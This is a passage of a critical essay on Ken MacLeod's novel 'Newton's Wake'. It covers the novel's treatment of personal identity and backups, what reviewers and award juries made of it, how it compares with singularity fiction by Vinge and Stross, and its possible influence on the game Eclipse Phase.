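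The objection is that nothing passed from the dying woman to the new one. Her family could have made the second body while the first was still alive, and shooting either of the two Lucindas would still have killed someone. Lucinda creates a similar situation with Shlaim in the opening chapter. One Shlaim is in the box with the data while another is in her suit, talking about how much carbon the relic contains. If the data destroyed the one in the box, the one in the suit would feel nothing. They cannot both be the same individual, though each remembers being the professor. So remembering a life is not enough to make someone, including the restored Lucinda, the person who lived it.

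Lucinda could reply that people care about someone carrying on with their memories and plans, not about strict identity, and that having two such people is no worse than having one. If so, she has lost very little by dying. But the Shlaim in the box also has the professor's memories and plans, so he matters as much as she does, and she has no right to use him as bait. She can't easily count her own copy as herself while treating his as disposable.

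Markus says that the revived are not really you, except perhaps legally. He also thinks the novel makes personal memory look untrustworthy in a society that can copy and restore people, which weakens the main reason for believing that anyone has survived. Stepney noticed that a character restored from a backup seems to remember something that happened to the original after the backup was made. She could not tell whether this was MacLeod's mistake, her own, or a deliberate clue. If it was a clue, something did pass from the original to the copy, and the objection above fails.

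Kara.Reviews complains that MacLeod brings up the identity crisis that comes with uploading and resurrection but never expands on it, even though this is the first time Lucinda has died. Phil thinks the metaphysics feels tacked on to a story about rival powers. At Boundary's Edge disagrees and thinks the book is at its best when it deals with bringing back the dead. Rawdon says the climax depends on the ambiguity of recorded personalities, so MacLeod can't have forgotten the subject, though Rawdon had trouble caring about any of the characters' views on it.

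Kara.Reviews seems to be right about the missing discussion. No reviewer describes a scene in which the restored Lucinda seriously asks whether she is the same woman, though her first death is an obvious occasion for one. But the opening chapter does develop the question through Lucinda's actions. She copies a man into danger with a moment's pity, and she adjusts his face so she won't have to think about it.

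Backups also seem to have changed her idea of kindness. When Armand asks about the people in the aircars that her team shot down, she realises that some of them may be in pain and beyond repair, so she offers to have her robots shoot them. She means it as a favour and is put out when he refuses. A little later, technicians from the Black Sickle arrive to revive the casualties, and she asks Armand in surprise whether his people don't take backups. The Black Sickle was the bogeyman of her childhood, and her jaw trembles at the name. MacLeod does not explain there why she finds them so frightening. Perhaps keeping a dead professor in her suit helps her imagine what the people who revived her might do.

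## Reviews and the novel's place in singularity fiction

Most reviewers enjoyed *Newton's Wake*, including several who thought MacLeod had done too little with its ideas. They praised its jokes and inventiveness. Their most common complaint was that he had crammed too much into it.

### The jokes

coalescent wrote about the book on 27 May 2004, the morning after the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA) held its monthly meeting in a cellar bar, where a *Telegraph* journalist interviewed MacLeod. The audience hardly discussed the new novel, perhaps because people thought the earlier series were more complex. This was a slight disappointment to coalescent, who had read it specially and found more joy in it at simply being science fiction than in anything else that year.

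Much of the comedy comes from Benjamin Ben-Ami, the Eurydicean playwright behind *Rebels and Returners*. He turns twentieth- and twenty-first-century history into grand drama and gets it badly wrong. Stoddard describes a blank-verse play about the fall of the Soviet Union, with Leonid Brezhnev as its tragic hero. In 2004, Publishers Weekly found "outrageously funny patches" in the book and singled out *Jesus Koresh: Martyred Messiah*, whose villains are "the Emperor Reno and the Empress Hilary". The real David Koresh led a religious sect at Waco, Texas, where he and dozens of his followers died in 1993 at the end of a siege by federal agents. Janet Reno, the attorney general, approved the final assault.

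Stoddard also enjoyed a scene in which two singers portray human beings as the monsters of a machine world and announce, "We're the Great Old Ones now!" The Great Old Ones are creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, so alien that encountering them drives people mad. The line may be the book's best joke about its own subject, since everywhere else the machines are the ones nobody can understand.

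Stepney (2009) quotes a line about a virtual planet whose four billion inhabitants build prayer wheels in the hope of crashing God with too many requests. The Cloggie booklog's reviewer (2004) was relieved to find MacLeod back on form after the Engines of Light trilogy, and credited "a very Scottish sort of realism" with keeping the wilder ideas believable.

The novel is conspicuously Scottish. In the sample chapter, one of the team says that the drizzle reminds him of Scotland, and Lucinda's great-great-grandmother jeers, "Divil you were ever in Scotland". The At Boundary's Edge reviewer, writing in June 2026, found the Glaswegian impenetrable at times but thought it brought the Carlyles alive. The reviewer also says that MacLeod's Asian communists speak the worst broken English since *The Man in the High Castle*, Philip K. Dick's 1962 novel. That is a weakness in a book that draws so much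 of its humor from how people talk.

### Too much in too few pages

Publishers Weekly called the novel "over-packed" and had trouble keeping the AO, the KE (the Knights of Enlightenment) and the DK straight. Kara.Reviews found these factions cardboard and thought most of their representatives were stock characters who help the protagonists along. At Boundary's Edge gave the book four out of five, but felt that it fizzled out shortly before the end and should have been the start of a longer series. MacLeod had just finished a trilogy and wanted a setting he could use once and discard, which probably explains why the book is so crowded. *MacLeod, Ken -- Newton's Wake*, an online book log entry whose writer had forgotten every detail of the plot and reread the book by accident, praises the novel for not being part of a series.

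Reviewers disagreed most sharply about the ending. Kara.Reviews lost track of the plot when a character called Kevin drags Lucinda out of a meeting on Eurydice. After that, she could not tell whom Lucinda was working with or why, and so could not see how Lucinda had changed. Up to then she had been ready to give the book three stars. Stepney was also confused, but called it "a good sort of confusion". She describes a plot that starts slowly, builds exponentially and finally "screeches off to infinity".

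Kara.Reviews lost track of human characters, and that kind of confusion can arise without a superhuman mind. This weakens a possible defense of the last chapters, that MacLeod wants events to outrun the reader because a mathematical singularity also goes to infinity. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would feel like that to anyone caught in it.

Other critics wanted more of the arguments found in the earlier books. Stoddard called the novel "Kenneth MacLeod Lite" and warned that readers of the two previous series would find few new ideas. Speculiction's *Review of Newton's Wake by Ken Macleod* (2019) suggests that it may be his most conventional novel, with a plot that could have been written at any time in the past seventy years and only the politics to identify it as his. Both reviewers thought the book might suit a wider audience. At Boundary's Edge calls it a good introduction to MacLeod,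 but Markus would have newcomers start with the Engines of Light, the trilogy that had disappointed the Cloggie booklog's reviewer.

### Awards

Voters and judges shortlisted *Newton's Wake* for two awards, but it won neither. It was one of six novels on the BSFA shortlist for 2004 and lost to Ian McDonald's *River of Gods*, according to *British SF Association Awards 2005*, a page on sfadb, an online database of science fiction prizes. Locus Online's *Campbell Award Finalists* (2005) lists it among the finalists for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which a panel of judges gave to Richard Morgan's *Market Forces*, according to sfadb's *John W Campbell Memorial Award 2005*. The award is named after the editor who told his writers that nobody could portray a superhuman mind convincingly, and MacLeod does not try to portray one in this novel.

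Although MacLeod is a former Trotskyist, the Libertarian Futurist Society made the novel a finalist for its Prometheus Award. Stoddard, whose review appeared in the group's newsletter, was delighted by a society in the book that practises most of free-market capitalism as socialist doctrine and quotes Marx and Mao to justify it. *Locus* put the novel on its recommended reading list for 2004. The index Author Wars lists reviews by Gary K. Wolfe and Russell Letson in *Locus* that year, and one by Graham Sleight in *The New York Review of Science Fiction* in January 2005.

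### The opera and the warning

Speculiction's complaint that the book is conventional assumes that MacLeod was not being conventional on purpose. coalescent had argued in 2004 that he was.

"Space opera" began as an insult modelled on "soap opera", but MacLeod takes the term literally by putting an opera into the story. On coalescent's reading, Ben-Ami's production shows how artificial opera is, and the reader then notices that space opera is artificial in the same way. "This isn't a plausible future," coalescent writes. Wormholes, death rays and aircars might have made a believable one fifty years earlier, but by 2004 they were a construction "as ludicrous in its way as any pure fantasy". Coalescent had a nagging feeling that the characters knew this and were only dressing up to say MacLeod's lines.

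Speculiction's reviewer, writing fifteen years later, also thinks that MacLeod sets stage props beside supposedly real space battles so that readers will compare them, and finds the device rather obvious. The plot supports this reading. Stepney reports that the real mayhem breaks out during Ben-Ami's show, which, like the novel, is about the aftermath of the Hard Rapture.

If coalescent is right, the novel is harder to read as a warning about AI. Ben-Ami turns the deaths at Waco into a melodrama with an emperor in it. MacLeod may be treating runaway AI just as freely, in which case he doesn't mean the takeover within minutes or the mass uploading as a forecast. coalescent also notices digs at people who can't tell an author's opinions from his characters', and these may apply to readers who search the book for MacLeod's own warning.

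However, the things coalescent finds ludicrous nearly all belong to the twenty-fourth century. A reader can doubt the aircars and still believe that weapons software might get out of control, which Markus found all too likely. Ben-Ami's plays are also absurd, but they are about events that really happened. Someone who knew the twentieth century only from his work would be wrong about almost everything, but right that the Soviet Union fell and that people died at Waco. *Newton's Wake* could get the details of an AI catastrophe just as wrong and still be right that one is possible. The evidence for that possibility would have to come from outside the novel, just as the evidence for the deaths at Waco comes from outside the plays.

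Publishers Weekly thought the satire was aimed at Americans instead, and that MacLeod was getting them to see themselves as others see them, in an unflattering light. American weapons start the catastrophe in the book, and the Americans who survive it are gawky farmers. In 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, MacLeod, who is British, may have been more worried about the United States than about its software.

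### Who avoids the singularity?

Stoddard uses the term "Avoided Singularity" for stories that keep the event "comfortably offstage". The term seems to fit *Newton's Wake*, even though a singularity wrecks the Earth, because MacLeod avoids depicting the event, which happened to his characters' ancestors.

Stoddard compares the method to E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, an early space opera series. Smith's superhuman Arisians mostly stay out of sight and appear occasionally to help the plot along. The relics in *Newton's Wake* serve the same purpose by supplying the gates, the enemies and a reason to fight over Eurydice, and MacLeod never has to write dialogue for them.

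The word "comfortably" in the definition is doubtful, because although the Hard Rapture itself happens offstage, its victims and products are in nearly every scene. Shlaim, who has been turned into software, is in Lucinda's suit from the first chapter. The colonists' ship had a posthuman AI on board, and if the quantum angels exist, they are everywhere. MacLeod does leave out superhuman minds with a point of view. The label fits him well in that narrower sense, but by Stoddard's own account of the difficulty, it would then fit almost every writer.

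Stephens, in his 2015 thesis, puts MacLeod in the opposite camp, with Stross, Cory Doctorow, Greg Egan and others who refuse to go around the singularity as Vinge did. They "proceed directly through the unknowable", showing how it feels to the people it happens to. The only MacLeod novel Stephens cites is *The Cassini Division*, for the joke about nerds. *Newton's Wake* is set after the singularity. It is much closer to *Marooned in Realtime*, which Stephens describes as "an archaeology of the future", though MacLeod's archaeologists carry guns.

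Stephens argues more broadly that these writers treat the singularity as an "elastic metaphor" to be questioned for what it reveals about the present, not as a date to wait for. He is hard on stories that fail to do this. His main example is Tom Purdom's "Bank Run", in which an investment banker still has great power on a planet without a government, although machines can manufacture almost anything. Stephens concludes that the singularity has changed nothing in such a story, and that the author has merely projected the economics of his own day onto the future.

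*Newton's Wake* looks open to the same charge. Centuries after the singularity, the galaxy contains Glasgow gangsters and a communist power that, according to At Boundary's Edge, has its own Mount Rushmore of Lenin, Mao and Kim Il-sung. MacLeod plainly finds the survival of the old politics funny. He also has a better excuse for it than Purdom, because his characters are descended from people the singularity missed and so had no particular reason to acquire new politics.

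Reading the singularity as a metaphor doesn't settle whether one could happen, though Stephens sometimes writes as if it did. In 2015 he called the popular picture of a superior AI displacing humanity "laughably dated", a judgment that is harder to defend now.

### Compared with Vinge and Stross

An author who puts humans and superhuman minds in the same universe must decide where the minds go and what to leave for the humans. Vinge and Stross chose differently from MacLeod.

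| Novel | Where the superhuman minds are | What humans can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) | In the Transcend, the outermost region of the galaxy | Travel faster than light and use advanced AI, but only well away from the galactic core |
| *Singularity Sky* (Stross, 2003) | Somewhere unseen, watching over human space | Almost anything except travel back in time |
| *Newton's Wake* (MacLeod, 2004) | Gone, perhaps into the fabric of the universe | Use gates and relics they don't understand |
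| *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) | In the solar system, which they are taking apart | Live in plenty, further and further from home |

Vinge's limits on intelligence protect people nearer the core, because a Power that followed them there would lose much of its intelligence. People get into trouble by going outwards, as human researchers do at the start of *A Fire Upon the Deep* when they open an ancient archive at the edge of the Transcend and wake something terrible. Lucinda makes the same mistake on a smaller scale, but MacLeod's galaxy has no such limits, so she could have made it anywhere the AIs left a machine.

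The Cloggie booklog notes that the backstory of *Newton's Wake* resembles that of Stross's *Singularity Sky*, in which nine-tenths of the Earth's population vanishes one day. A superintelligence called the Eschaton has moved them to planets across the galaxy. It leaves them a message forbidding them to interfere with its past, because changing history might prevent it from existing. If a civilisation tries, its star may explode.

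MacLeod also has to stop his faster-than-light travellers from changing the past, but he bases the rule on Hawking's conjecture about physics, so Lucinda can step through a gate without worrying about offending anyone. Stross's characters, however, know one thing that their superintelligence wants and can plan around it, while the Carlyles have no such knowledge. As for influence, Stross's book appeared in July 2003, about eight months before MacLeod's, but the two men were friends and may simply have been talking about the same things.

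*Accelerando* is the bleakest of the four about living near superhuman minds. Its posthumans, the Vile Offspring, want only computing power. In Stephens's account, they behave much like multinational corporations and practise Economics 2.0, in which ordinary people cannot compete. They grind up the Earth and the other inner planets to build enormous processors. The humans, though rich by any earlier standard, have to retreat to Saturn and eventually to a brown dwarf outside the solar system.

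Stross therefore supplies a motive that MacLeod leaves out, which is greed. Because greed is easy to understand, it makes the Vile Offspring less alien. If MacLeod's AIs had also been greedy, they would have left no ruins for the Carlyles to rob.

MacLeod's humans are also surprisingly capable as long as they are dealing with other humans. In the sample chapter, the team's biologist finds terrestrial genes in the DNA of the local plants and works out which make of terraforming machine the settlers used. Lucinda's great-great-grandmother expects to break the settlers' encryption in about an hour, but neither she nor the biologist can do anything with the scan of the relic.

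### Did the novel influence anyone?

The most likely candidate is *Eclipse Phase*, a role-playing game that Posthuman Studios published in 2009, whose setting would be familiar to readers of *Newton's Wake*. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Eclipse Phase*, rogue AIs fought a war against humanity and then escaped to the stars, taking millions of forcibly uploaded minds with them. Self-improving war machines roam a ruined Earth, and the survivors keep backups and can return from death in new bodies. The game's introduction, *What is Eclipse Phase?*, adds technology salvaged from the AIs and dangerous objects from beyond a set of gates.

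Still, there is no good evidence that the game borrowed from MacLeod. SF Encyclopedia traces the game to novels by Stross, Egan, Morgan, Alastair Reynolds and Walter Jon Williams, and to older works including Frederik Pohl's Heechee books, but does not mention MacLeod. Pohl was writing in the 1970s about prospectors who risk their lives in abandoned alien ships they do not understand, so MacLeod and the game's designers could both have got the idea of dangerous salvage from him.

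The game's rulebook has a page of references, but whether a novel appears there proves little about its influence. Posthuman Studios calls the list incomplete. In *Scifi reading apropriate to the setting?*, a thread started by Grabula on the game's forum, one player calls the list enormous, and another is surprised to find *City of Pearl* on it because he remembers no singularity in that novel. A third player thinks the most noticeable influences are Morgan and David Brin. The studio also directs gamemasters to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford to study threats to human survival, so some of the game's ideas about AI may not have come from novels.

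Steve Jackson Games recommended MacLeod's four Fall Revolution novels in its bibliography for *Transhuman Space*, a similar game from 2002.
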